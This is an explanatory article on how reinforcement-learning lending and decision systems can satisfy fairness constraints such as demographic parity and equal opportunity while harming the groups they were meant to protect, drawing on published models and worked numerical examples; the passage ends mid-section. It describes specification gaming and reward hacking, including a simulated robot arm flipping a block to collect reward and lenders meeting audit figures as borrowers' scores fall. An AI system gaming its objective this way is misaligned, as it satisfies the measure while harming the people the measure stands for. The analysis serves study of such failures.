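# How fairness terms are gamed in sequential reinforcement-learning decision systems

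## What a fairness term is and when it is being gamed

Banks, employers, tax offices and hospitals use software to make repeated decisions, such as whom to lend to, hire or inspect. Reinforcement learning is one way to build such software. The system makes a decision, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things went, and over many rounds shifts toward decisions that bring more reward. If the reward covers only profit or accuracy, one group of people may end up with most of the refusals or inspections. To make the system treat groups fairly, designers add a fairness term to its objective, in the form of a constraint, a penalty or a welfare function.

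A system can satisfy a fairness term and produce good audit figures while the people the designer wanted to protect are no better off, or are worse off. Most of what researchers know about this comes from theory and simulation, and the usual example is a bank.

### A lender that meets the same groups repeatedly

The bank receives applications from two groups, A and B, over repeated rounds. Every applicant has a credit score, and scores in group A are lower on average. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model in which the bank profits and the borrower's score rises if the loan is repaid, while the bank loses money and the score falls if the borrower defaults. A refused applicant's score does not change. With no fairness term, the bank lends to everyone above its break-even score, which is the same for both groups. This unconstrained lender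 is the baseline for judging any fairness term.

Liu and colleagues follow the bank for one round. The standard tool for many rounds is a Markov decision process, which describes problems where each decision changes the situation that later decisions start from. Wen, Bastani and Topcu (2019), in *Fairness with Dynamics*, model the loan problem this way. The state is what the bank knows about an applicant, which is their group and two counts that work like a tally of past repayments and defaults. The action is to offer or deny a loan. With counts of 3 and 1, the bank estimates a 75% chance of repayment. A repaid loan makes the counts 4 and 1 (80%), and a default makes them 3 and 2 (60%). In their model, a refusal can also increase the default count, because a refused applicant may turn to more expensive credit and end up poorer.

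The reward in each round is the bank's expected profit, less an allowance for risk. A policy is the rule that maps the state to a decision, possibly with some randomness. Discounting makes later rewards count for less: with a discount factor γ of 0.9, a profit ten rounds away has about 35% of the weight of a profit today. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected discounted total,

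$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right].$$

The reward $r_t$ goes to the bank. Wen and colleagues measure the applicants' benefit separately, and their fairness constraint applies to that benefit. An applicant gets 1 for a loan offer and 0 for a refusal, so a loan that ends in default and wrecks the borrower's credit still counts as a full benefit. Many of the problems with fairness terms start with a choice like this about how to measure benefit.

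### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity means that the bank approves the same share of applicants in both groups. This share is called the selection rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed an alternative called equal opportunity, which compares only the applicants who would repay. It means that the bank approves the same share of these applicants in both groups. This share is called the true positive rate (TPR).

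An example shows how widely these criteria can diverge from each other and from applicants' interests. Suppose four of every ten applicants in group A would repay a loan, and eight of every ten in group B. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 10 points, and defaulting lowers it by 20. The figures are illustrative, but the form of the example follows Liu and colleagues. All entries are per ten applicants.

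| Policy | Group | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Selection rate | TPR | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | A | 4 | 0 | 40% | 100% | +4 |
| Unconstrained | B | 8 | 0 | 80% | 100% | +8 |
| Equal rates at 80% | A | 4 | 4 | 80% | 100% | −4 |
| Equal rates at 80% | B | 8 | 0 | 80% | 100% | +8 |
| Equal rates at 40% | A | 1 | 3 | 40% | 25% | −5 |
| Equal rates at 40% | B | 4 | 0 | 40% | 50% | +4 |

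The unconstrained lender in the table knows exactly who will repay and lends to those people. It fails demographic parity but passes equal opportunity. A perfectly accurate lender always passes equal opportunity but fails parity whenever the groups repay at different rates, which is a large part of Hardt and colleagues' case for equal opportunity.

The middle policy selects 80% of each group. It satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity exactly, but group A's mean score falls by four points. To reach 80% in group A, the bank has to lend to four people who will default. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the TPR is independent of false positives (here, approved applicants who default), so it does not count these four borrowers.

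An even simpler way to pass is to make the same decision for everybody. Hardt and colleagues note that this satisfies their stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires equal false positive rates as well as equal TPRs. A bank that refuses everybody therefore has a gap of zero on every measure in this section.

Equal opportunity is also hard to measure, because a bank never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Cimpean and colleagues describe the same gap in hiring, where an employer can judge only the people it hired, and in fraud detection, where someone must manually check a transaction to establish whether it was fraudulent. In a working system, the TPR is therefore an estimate, and the policy's refusals determine which data go into it.

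### Three places to put the term

A designer can impose parity as a hard constraint by maximising $J(\pi)$ over only those policies whose gap between groups is zero or, as in the experiments of Wen and colleagues, no larger than a tolerance such as 0.1. A softer option is to subtract a penalty, so that the objective becomes $J(\pi)-\lambda\,\Phi(\text{gap})$, where Φ grows with the size of the gap and λ sets the penalty's weight. Liu and colleagues show for their one-round bank that λ = 0 gives the unconstrained policy and that the solution approaches the hard-constrained one as λ grows without limit. In training, the two approaches are often hard to tell apart, because many algorithms enforce a constraint through a multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls once the policy meets it.

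The remaining option drops the gap altogether. A welfare function takes the utility of each group or person and combines them into one number to maximise, usually in a way that favours the worse-off. Alpha-fairness and Nash welfare are the best-known families. Cimpean and colleagues observe that this approach suits problems whose single objective is to divide up a resource. It also makes everything depend on how the designer measures utility, a question that a constraint on approval rates seems to avoid. (It doesn't really avoid it. Counting every approval as 1 is a measure of utility too.)

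### What counts as gaming

A policy games a fairness term when it scores well on the term while the condition the term stands for goes unmet or gets worse. This is a special case of a broader problem with artificial agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes it as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. The same applies to lending. Saying that a policy games a fairness term does not imply any intent, including an intent to discriminate. It means that training raised the value of a term that failed to capture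 the intended condition.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the idea a formal shape. They call two objectives hackable if some pair of policies exists that the objectives rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

The table contains such a pair. Moving from the unconstrained lender to equal rates at 80% cuts the approval gap from 40 percentage points to zero, but it turns group A's four-point gain into a four-point loss. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, such a reversal always exists unless the two objectives rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Their theorem covers objectives that add up rewards over the states and actions a policy visits. The absolute gap between two groups is not such a sum, so the proof does not apply directly,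 but it suggests that safe proxies are rare.

Hackability means only that gaming could happen. Deciding whether it has happened requires a threshold, which *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases on a base policy. Under the paper's definition, a proxy must correlate with the true objective under the base policy's behaviour, which excludes proxies that nobody would have chosen in good faith. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true objective lower than the base policy would have.

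This fits lending surprisingly well if the unconstrained lender is the base policy. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score, because a bank can lose the whole principal but gain only the interest. Every loan the unconstrained lender approves therefore comes with an expected gain for the borrower, and approval rates look like an excellent stand-in for well-being until a fairness term pushes lending past break-even. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold then coincides with what Liu and colleagues call relative harm, which means that the group ends lower than it would under the unconstrained lender. Active harm means that the group's average outcome falls. Group A suffers both under equal rates at 80%. The plain definition of gaming is somewhat broader than either, because it also covers a fairness term that was supposed to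 improve matters but changed nothing.

Three different failures can produce the same bad result, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes the criterion is a poor proxy, and an optimiser does harm by following it, even without exploiting a loophole. The remedy is then to change the criterion. For example, with equal rates at 80%, the bank has already selected every applicant in group A who will repay, and no other selection at that rate would serve the group better. The bank has reason to choose this rate if group B is much larger than group A, because a few defaults in A then cost less than turning away good customers in B. Liu and colleagues prove that parity can cause harm in this way when the protected group is a small enough share of the population. Much of the literature on fairness over time demonstrates this failure and calls it delayed impact.

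In other cases a decent policy would satisfy the criterion, but the learner finds a worse one that also satisfies it. Equal rates at 40% is an example. The bank could have met parity at the same rate by approving the four people in group A who would repay, for a gain of four points instead of a loss of five. Hardt and colleagues warn that parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, and that this can arise naturally when training data on one group are scarce. Cimpean and colleagues describe a hiring version in which an employer takes on under-qualified women to meet the quota and later cites their performance as a reason to hire more men. One can check for this kind of gaming by holding the criterion fixed and looking for another policy that meets it equally well and leaves the group better off. If one exists, better data or a different training method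 might be enough, without a new criterion.

A competent profit-maximiser would not choose the 40% policy in the model of Liu and colleagues. They show that, at any given selection rate, lending to the highest scorers is best for both the bank and the group, as long as profit and score gains both rise with the score. A lender would select carelessly only if it had bad information or little incentive to look closely.

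Finally, the recipients may manipulate the inputs. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a college-admission environment in ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulated environments from Google, where students can change their features at different costs, for instance through preparation courses. A borrower could similarly move money into an account before applying. If the better-off members of group A can afford this and the poorer ones can't, approval rates may equalise without the loans reaching the people the designer meant to help. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classes this as adversarial Goodhart, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy. There is less evidence on this kind of gaming, and *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*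 (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lists strategic behaviour among the topics that relatively few studies of long-term fairness have modelled.

### Why repetition matters

A fairness criterion that is met today can fail later because the decisions change the population. Wen and colleagues tested this in simulation, using repayment data based on FICO credit scores and a tolerance of 0.10 on the gap in loan offers. A lender that ignored race and had no fairness constraint produced a gap of 0.42. A lender that enforced parity as if the population would never change produced a gap of 0.14. One that accounted for the changes kept the gap to 0.10, and its reward was barely lower than the unconstrained lender's (10.40 against 10.43). For equal opportunity, the corresponding gaps were 0.37, 0.11 and 0.10.

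Their fourth lender had a gap of zero, which made it the best of the four by the fairness term alone, and a reward of 10.00. It achieved that gap by offering everyone loans with the same probability, regardless of their ability to repay.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Wen and colleagues chose several parameters by hand, including the damage from a refusal. *FairSense* (2025), a paper on simulating long-term fairness, notes that such results generally depend on how closely the simulated environment matches the real one.

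Repeated decisions change the data as well as people's scores and wealth. A bank that has rarely lent to a group knows little about how reliably its members repay, so it may overestimate their risk and keep refusing them. Gohar and colleagues describe a similar cycle in policing, where sending more officers to an area leads to more recorded incidents there, which are then used to justify sending more officers.

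The pool of applicants can also change. Suppose that five of the six group A applicants refused by the unconstrained lender in the table stop applying. The lender now approves four of the five remaining applicants in group A, or 80%, the same rate as in group B. Demographic parity then holds even though no additional person has received a loan.

Anyone adding a fairness term to a sequential decision system must first decide whether to equalize the decisions or what happens to people after them. They must also decide over what period to measure equality and whether to count people who have stopped applying. The answers may differ when the system allocates inspections, college places or vaccine doses instead of loans. The designer then chooses how to train with a penalty or constraint, or gives up on parity and chooses a welfare function, which has its own loopholes. Finally, someone has to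 test the trained policy, preferably on measures left out of the training objective.

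## Choosing between equal decisions and equal outcomes

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are decision-level criteria. An auditor computes both from approvals and refusals, but equal opportunity also requires repayment records or estimates. An outcome-level criterion uses what happens to people afterwards, such as whether their credit scores rise. The two kinds of criteria can conflict badly. Liu and colleagues show that whether they do depends mostly on how much a default hurts the borrower compared with the bank, and on the relative size of the groups.

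### The outcome curve

In their one-round model, π_j(x) is the share of group j with score x, τ_j(x) is the probability that the bank lends to a member of the group with that score, and ρ(x) is the chance of repayment. A loan at score x brings the bank an expected profit of

$$u(x)=u_+\,\rho(x)+u_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

where $u_+$ is the gain from a repaid loan and $u_-$ (a negative number) the loss from a default. The borrower's expected score change has the same form, with a gain $c_+$ and a penalty $c_-$:

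$$\Delta(x)=c_+\,\rho(x)+c_-\,(1-\rho(x)).$$

Summing over everyone who gets a loan gives the change in the group's mean score,

$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x).$$

Refused applicants contribute zero.

A profit-maximising bank lends from the highest score down, so a group's selection rate determines who in the group gets loans. Liu and colleagues call the plot of Δμ against the selection rate the outcome curve. The curve starts at zero and rises as long as the next borrower can expect to gain. It then peaks and falls, because each further borrower has a lower score than the last. Relative harm begins past the peak, when the curve drops below the level the unconstrained lender would have produced. Active harm begins if the curve falls below zero. Relative harm can also occur at low selection rates, when the bank lends less than the unconstrained lender would.

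Because a profitable loan is assumed to raise the borrower's expected score too ($u(x)>0$ implies $\Delta(x)>0$, the paper's Assumption 1), the unconstrained lender causes no active harm. Suppose a default costs the bank four times what a repayment earns it, but costs the borrower only twice what a repayment gains. The bank then breaks even at a repayment chance of 80% and the borrower at 67%. (The absence of harm is a claim about the average. Some of these borrowers will still default and end up worse off.)

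The same assumption means that the unconstrained bank often stops short of the peak. People with a repayment chance between 67% and 80% would gain from a loan on average, but the bank would lose money on them. A fairness criterion can help by pushing the bank to lend in this range, but neither parity nor equal opportunity stops it from going on to lend to people below 67%.

### A worked example

In this example, the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, while the borrower's score rises by 75 on repayment and falls by 150 on default. For a borrower who repays with probability $\rho$, the bank's expected profit is $u=5\rho-4$ and the expected score change is $\Delta=225\rho-150$. The populations here are invented, but the method is from Liu and colleagues.

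| Chance of repayment | Bank's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected score change | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | 20% | 90% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | +18.75 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 | 60% | 10% |

The unconstrained lender approves only the people in the first row. Group A's mean score rises by 0.20 × 52.5 = 10.5 points, and group B's by 0.90 × 52.5 = 47.25.

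Group A's outcome curve is therefore at +10.5 when the selection rate is 20%. Lending to the next 20% adds 0.20 × 18.75 = 3.75 points, which brings the curve to its peak of +14.25 at 40%. Each additional percentage point then lowers the curve by 0.375 points, so it returns to +10.5 at 50% and crosses zero at 78%.

Under demographic parity the bank has to pick one rate for both groups. It raises that rate for as long as the next borrowers in line, taken together and weighted by group size, bring in a profit. With $g_A$ and $g_B$ as the groups' shares of the population, it continues while

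$$g_A\,u(\text{next in A})+g_B\,u(\text{next in B})>0.$$

| Common selection rate | Next borrowers (A, B) | Marginal profit if A is 20% of the population | Marginal profit if A is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.9, 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 20–40% | 0.75, 0.9 | 0.2(−0.25) + 0.8(0.5) = +0.35 | 0.4(−0.25) + 0.6(0.5) = +0.20 |
| 40–90% | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.2(−1.5) + 0.8(0.5) = +0.10 | 0.4(−1.5) + 0.6(0.5) = −0.30 |
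| 90–100% | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.50 | −1.50 |

If group A makes up 20% of the population, the bank raises its selection rate to 90%. Group A's change is then 14.25 − 0.50 × 37.5 = −4.5 points, which is active harm. If group A makes up 40% of the population, the bank stops at a selection rate of 40%, and group A gains 14.25 points, the maximum on its curve.

The approval gap is zero in both cases, but the burden of closing it falls on different people. In the first case, group B keeps its 90% approval rate and its 47.25 points, and the bank closes the gap by lending to people in group A who are as likely to default as to repay. In the second, the bank closes most of the gap by turning away good borrowers in group B, and group B's gain drops to 21 points. The bank switches from the first method to the second when group A's share, which is unrelated to anyone's creditworthiness, passes 25%.

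In this example, the bank picks the best applicants it can find at every rate, and it exploits no loophole. The criterion itself is the poor choice, so a better training algorithm would only reach the −4.5 more reliably.

### Equal opportunity can be too generous or too stingy

Liu and colleagues prove that parity and equal opportunity can each leave the disadvantaged group better off than the unconstrained lender does, for some intermediate range of group sizes (Corollary 3.2). Both can also harm a small group (Corollaries 3.3 and 3.4). Equal opportunity only partly deserves its reputation as the safer criterion.

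In the example, 63 of every 100 people in group A would be expected to repay a loan: 18 from the first row, 15 from the second and 30 from the third. The unconstrained lender lends to 18 of them, a true positive rate of 29%. In group B the rate is 94%. To equalise these rates, the bank lends more in group A, less in group B, or both.

Under equal opportunity, if group A makes up more than roughly 20.2% of the population, the two groups' true positive rates meet at 52%. The bank lends to 40% of group A, which again gains 14.25 points. So when group A's share is between 20.2% and 25%, equal opportunity gives the group its best outcome, while parity lowers its scores. Below 20.2%, group A loses 5.5 points under equal opportunity, slightly worse than under parity. The bank raises the group's true positive rate to 94%, which requires approving nearly 93% of the group, a higher share than in group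 B. Almost half of group A's eventual repayers have only a 50% chance of repaying, so the bank can't reach them without also lending to an equal number of people who will default.

Corollary 3.5 gives a cleaner comparison under three assumptions: the two groups' score distributions differ only by a shift, the chance of repayment rises linearly with the score, and lending to everyone above group A's own average would raise that group's mean score. Under these assumptions, equal opportunity improves group A's scores whenever parity does, and for some group sizes it improves them while parity causes active harm. The score distributions in the example have very different shapes, so equal opportunity could do worse than parity there.

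Corollary 3.6 shows that equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than an unconstrained lender would, which parity never does. This happens when the chance of repaying varies widely within group A, the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of group A has a 95% chance of repaying and the rest only 5%, while group B splits evenly between 90% and 60%. An unconstrained bank that requires an 80% chance of repaying approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B. But it reaches 89% of group A's repayers and only 60% of group B's, so group A is favoured by the measure of equal opportunity. If the groups are equally large, the bank satisfies equal opportunity by cutting group A's approvals from 30% to about 20%, and the group's average gain falls from 19 points to 13.

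Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule says which criterion gives better outcomes. One has to know the distributions.

### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850, to see where real distributions fall. They compared Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers, set their population shares to 18% and 82%, and estimated the chance of repayment at each score from actual records. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The score changes were +75 and −150, as in the example.

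When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity caused active harm, meaning the Black group's mean score fell. Equal opportunity did not, and the group's expected score change was about the same as under the unconstrained lender. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, neither criterion caused active harm. A bank with that ratio breaks even at a repayment chance of 91%, so it turns away many people whom a loan would help, and lending can increase more before it causes harm.

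The experiment uses real scores and repayment rates but assumes the consequences of lending, such as a 150-point drop in a borrower's score. It shows that parity could reach the harmful part of the curve for realistic populations if the penalties are of a plausible size, but it doesn't show that parity has harmed actual borrowers.

### How much does a refusal cost?

The model treats a refusal as harmless, unlike that of Wen and colleagues, and this assumption matters a good deal. Liu and colleagues show in a footnote how to include the harm of a refusal. The curve then keeps its general shape but shifts down, because a lender that refuses everyone now does harm too.

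In the worked example, suppose each refusal lowers a person's score by k points. The unconstrained lender refuses 80% of group A, so the group's change becomes 10.5 − 0.8k. Parity at a 90% approval rate gives −4.5 − 0.1k. The two are equal at k ≈ 21. Above that, group A does better under parity, which had looked harmful, than under no fairness term, although its scores still fall. A defender of parity can reasonably say that assuming k = 0 settles much of the question in advance.

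Liu and colleagues give a second argument for fairness criteria. So far the bank has known everyone's true repayment chance. If it systematically underestimates group A, it lends too little to the group, and fairness criteria become more useful as a correction. Suppose the bank mistakes group A's 0.9 borrowers for 0.75 borrowers. The unconstrained lender now approves nobody in group A, and the group gains nothing. Because this baseline is worse, any approval rate up to 78% now improves on it, whereas previously only rates between 20% and 50% did. Rates above 78% still harm the group, however, and parity still takes the bank to 90% when group A is 20% of the population.

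### Aiming at the outcome directly

If the goal is to improve group A's scores, the bank could maximise that improvement directly, without comparing the group to group B. Liu and colleagues propose maximising $\Delta\mu_A$ subject to a limit δ on how much profit the bank gives up. The solution is to lend from the highest score down until the bank reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit δ.

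With group A at 20% of the population, the unconstrained lender in the example earns 0.38 per head of population. An outcome-based lender, which also lends to the second row of group A, would earn 0.37 and raise group A's gain to 14.25 points, with no change for group B. Demographic parity would cut earnings to 0.22 and leave group A with a loss of 4.5 points. The outcome-based lender does far better for group A at a sixteenth of the cost, but it approves 40% of one group and 90% of the other, so a regulator who looked only at approval gaps would wrongly rank it below the demographic-parity lender.

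The weak point is the outcome model. Suppose the bank believes that a default lowers a score by 60 points when the true figure is 150. It then expects even a borrower with a 50% chance of repaying to gain 7.5 points, so it keeps lending until its budget runs out. If the budget equals the 0.16 that parity would have cost, the bank lends to 90% of group A, and the group loses 4.5 points, exactly as under parity, while the bank's reports show a sizable predicted gain. An outcome-level criterion computed from a model can therefore fail in much the same way as a decision-level one. This is a reason to check the model against what later happens to borrowers. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the design of strategies that are robust to such errors.

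The outcome-based objective ignores group B, so it can raise group A's scores while the gap between the groups grows. The gap does grow in the example, where group B still gains 47.25 points and group A gains 14.25. A designer who cares about the gap itself will not be satisfied with this result, however accurate the model is.

### Repeated lending can reverse the verdict

The one-round result has a more direct challenger. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, let the bank lend round after round and come out in favour of fairness constraints. They describe each group by a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1) of repayment chances, with a mean μ that moves according to

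$$\mu_{t+1}=\beta\,p_+\,\mu_+ + \nu\,(1-p_+).$$

Here $p_+$ is the share of the group that gets loans, and $\mu_+$ is the average chance that these borrowers repay. The factor β is slightly below 1 because defaults do more harm than repayments do good. Refusals move the group toward a low value ν.

The unconstrained lender is less benign here than in the one-round model. If the bank cares only about the current round, it applies the same cut-off to everyone, and both groups end up at the same mean. If it also values future profit, it may lend at a loss for a while to raise a group's mean and make the group more profitable later. It does this only for groups whose mean it can raise soon enough to recoup the money. In one example, with β = 0.99, ν = 0.2, an interest rate of 25% and a discount factor of 0.6, every group that starts with a mean of 0.76 or more converges to 0.976, while every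 group that starts lower converges to 0.617. Applicants from the disadvantaged group end up facing a much higher bar. This matters for reinforcement learning because a learner that maximises discounted future reward acts like the bank that values future profit.

A fairness constraint prevents the split. Williams and Kolter consider a family of constraints that includes demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cut-off for both groups. Under all of them the group with the lower mean never faces the higher cut-off. A lower cut-off leads to a higher long-run mean, at least above the point ν/β, so the group that is behind heads for a higher destination than the group that is ahead. The two must meet, and from then on they share the same path. The theorem requires the interest rate to be at most β/ν − 1, which keeps the bank's cut-off above that point. With the example's values the limit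 is 395%, so it is hardly restrictive. (The proof relies on the two paths crossing. It doesn't discuss whether groups that move in discrete steps could jump past each other.)

More lending is good here and dangerous in Liu and colleagues' one-round model partly because the horizons differ, but also because the two models differ on who benefits from a loan. From the formula above, a loan improves the group's next mean compared with a refusal whenever the borrower's chance of repaying exceeds ν/β, which is about 0.20 in the example. In the one-round model, where repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, the threshold is 0.67. Lending to an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying is therefore helpful in the first model but harmful in the second. Neither threshold was measured, and Williams and Kolter say they do not claim their model fits any particular data.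 A designer choosing between equal decisions and equal outcomes needs an estimate of this threshold more than a longer simulation.

Groups can also converge on a bad outcome. Williams and Kolter ran their model on the TransUnion data for Black and white borrowers, with an interest rate of 21%. Without constraints, the white group became much better off while the Black group stagnated. Equal opportunity improved both groups. A single cut-off also equalised outcomes, but it left both groups worse off than under any other policy. Demographic parity first lowered the white group's mean but eventually raised both groups above the white group's starting point. Evaluating demographic parity after one round would have missed this later gain, which is one reason to choose the evaluation period separately.

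Measurement errors do more damage in this model than in the one-round version. Williams and Kolter represent them with a parameter α that runs from 0, where the bank ranks applicants perfectly, to 1, where it effectively picks at random. The two groups still converge if α is the same for both, but if it differs they never do, except in trivial cases such as the bank refusing everyone. Banks usually have less data on minority borrowers, so we should expect α to differ. Liu and colleagues studied a different kind of error, in which the bank underestimates a whole group rather than having trouble telling its members apart, so their result doesn't contradict this one. Williams and Kolter note, however, that an earlier model with discrete states allowed groups to reach equality under some kinds of unequal error, so the conclusion seems to depend heavily on the model.

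### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

In the simulation by Williams and Kolter, the lender itself eventually does better under a fair policy. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when this happens more generally. They start with a menu of policies, each of which minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss}+\lambda\times\text{unfairness}$$

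on existing data, for a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1. On these data every policy on the menu is a genuine trade-off, in that none beats another on both counts. The bank then deploys a policy, scores change, and the same policy meets the changed population. A higher weight dominates a lower one if, at this second meeting, it is at least as good for the lender and for fairness and strictly better for one of them.

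For this to happen, the fairer policy has to change the population enough to make up for its higher initial loss, without using up its fairness advantage. This is surprisingly easy at the bank's break-even point. Suppose the same bank, which earns 1 if a loan is repaid and loses 4 if it isn't, lends to an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying. The expected profit today is zero. If the applicant repays, they come back with a higher score, and suppose this raises their chance of repayment to 90%. The next loan is then worth 0.5 to the bank. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses next time and loses nothing further. Lending therefore brings an expected future gain of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while refusing the applicant brings none. This agrees with Valdrighi and colleagues' general formula for the gain, the cost of a default times the rise in the repayment chance, or 4 × (0.9 − 0.8).

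Whether the bank collects this gain depends on how the designer measures unfairness. Valdrighi and colleagues compare an egalitarian measure, the gap between the groups' burdens, with a Rawlsian one (after the philosopher John Rawls), the burden of the worse-off group. If every refusal counts as an equal burden, the egalitarian measure is the parity gap. The Rawlsian measure never gives the bank a reason to approve fewer people in either group. Their main theorem is that, under the Rawlsian measure, every fairness weight below some positive level is dominated, provided that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person less costly to the lender than a refusal would. A lender that ignores fairness then does worse than it could, even by its own standards. The egalitarian measure can also improve when the bank refuses good applicants from the advantaged group.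 Under that measure, the result holds only if the gain on one group exceeds the loss on the other and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

The simulations support this. Valdrighi and colleagues drew 500,000 applicants from the credit-score data, 12% of them Black and 88% white, and computed policies for 200 fairness weights. In the first test, a repayment earned the lender 1 and a default cost it 5. Scores rose by 75 after a repayment and fell by 150 after a default and 50 after a refusal. Under the Rawlsian measure, the threshold stayed near 600 for white applicants and fell for Black applicants, and the lender's later loss fell for weights up to about 0.2. Under the egalitarian measure, the threshold for white applicants rose to 700 at weights near 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants,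 so ignoring fairness was its cheapest option.

They then varied the reward for repayment under the Rawlsian measure.

| Score gain after repayment | Fairness weights below this level are dominated | Threshold for Black applicants at this level (about 655 with no fairness weight) |
|---|---|---|
| +37.5 | about 0.09 | about 620 |
| +75 | about 0.19 | about 580 |
| +150 | about 0.27 | about 550 |

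The more a repaid loan helps the borrower, the stronger the lender's own case for fairness. The weights don't carry over to other systems, because Valdrighi and colleagues rescaled both objectives before combining them. The comparison also counts the lender's loss at the second meeting but not what the lower threshold cost it at the first. That cost is close to zero for applicants at the break-even point, so the theorem about small weights would probably still hold if the cost were included. The cost is unlikely to be negligible when the threshold drops by 100 points. The policies also use different thresholds for different groups, which the law may not allow in lending.

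Valdrighi and colleagues themselves point out a limit to the claim "better for both sides". In the results so far, the lender cared about profit and lost nothing by refusing someone. Many systems train on accuracy instead, where refusing a person who would have repaid counts as an error, so the lender can gain when people become less creditworthy. Suppose each error of either kind counts as 1, and an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, which stays the same after a repayment but falls to 10% after a default. If the lender refuses this applicant in both rounds, its expected error in the second round is 0.5. If it lends first, there is a 50% chance that the applicant defaults, after which a refusal is almost always correct. The expected second-round error drops to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, because the first loan can make the applicant less likely to repay and therefore easier to predict.

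Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a setting where a default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and nothing could raise it. As the fairness weight increased, the average repayment chance of Black applicants went down. The profit-based loss never improved on the unconstrained lender's, but the accuracy-based loss did. Low fairness weights were therefore dominated by the paper's definition, and a higher weight appeared to be better for both lender and applicants. This is gaming in the full sense, because both terms in the objective improve as the protected group becomes worse off. The cause is again a poor choice of measure, this time in the lender's loss as well as in the fairness term.

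Equal opportunity has a similar problem. Suppose the burden on a group counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, and a refusal lowers a person's score by more than a default does. The bank can then reduce the measured burden by refusing more people, because refusal makes them less creditworthy and they no longer count as wrongly refused when they reapply. An auditor who recomputed the true positive rate on the new population might see an improvement. To detect the damage, the auditor would have to track the scores of refused applicants from before the policy took effect.

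## Choosing the period over which fairness is measured

In the simulation by Williams and Kolter, demographic parity first lowered one group's average and later raised both groups' averages, so an auditor's verdict would have depended on the date of the audit. A designer writing a fairness term must also choose when to measure fairness. Gohar and colleagues define long-term fairness as fairness that a system achieves and maintains over a period, rather than in isolated decisions, but their definition does not specify how to combine the decisions within the period. A designer can require a small gap between the groups at every step, a small gap between their totals over the whole run, or a small discounted sum of gaps, in which later steps count for less.

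Let $n_g(t)$ be the number of applicants from group g at step t, $r_g(t)$ the share of them that the bank approves, and $d(t)=r_B(t)-r_A(t)$ the gap at that step. The three measures are then

$$\max_t|d(t)|,\qquad \left|\frac{\sum_t n_B(t)\,r_B(t)}{\sum_t n_B(t)}-\frac{\sum_t n_A(t)\,r_A(t)}{\sum_t n_A(t)}\right|,\qquad \left|\frac{\sum_t\gamma^t d(t)}{\sum_t\gamma^t}\right|.$$

The table applies them to three invented lenders over 60 steps, with a discount factor of 0.9.

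| Lender | Largest gap at any step | Gap in totals | Discounted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: approves 90% of both groups for 30 steps, then 40% of both, while group A grows from 10% to 40% of applicants | 0 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Swapping: favours group B by 40 points for 30 steps, then group A by 40 points | 40 points | 0 points | 37 points |
| Late: treats both groups equally for 30 steps, then favours group B by 40 points | 40 points | 20 points | 1.6 points |

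Each lender passes or nearly passes at least one measure and fails another. (The swapping and late lenders receive equal numbers of applications from both groups at every step.)

### Equal treatment at every step

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a Google lending experiment that tested the every-step version. A simulated bank sets a credit-score threshold for each group, as in the model of Liu and colleagues, but lends for many rounds. One version of the bank maximises profit, and another maximises profit subject to equal opportunity at every step.

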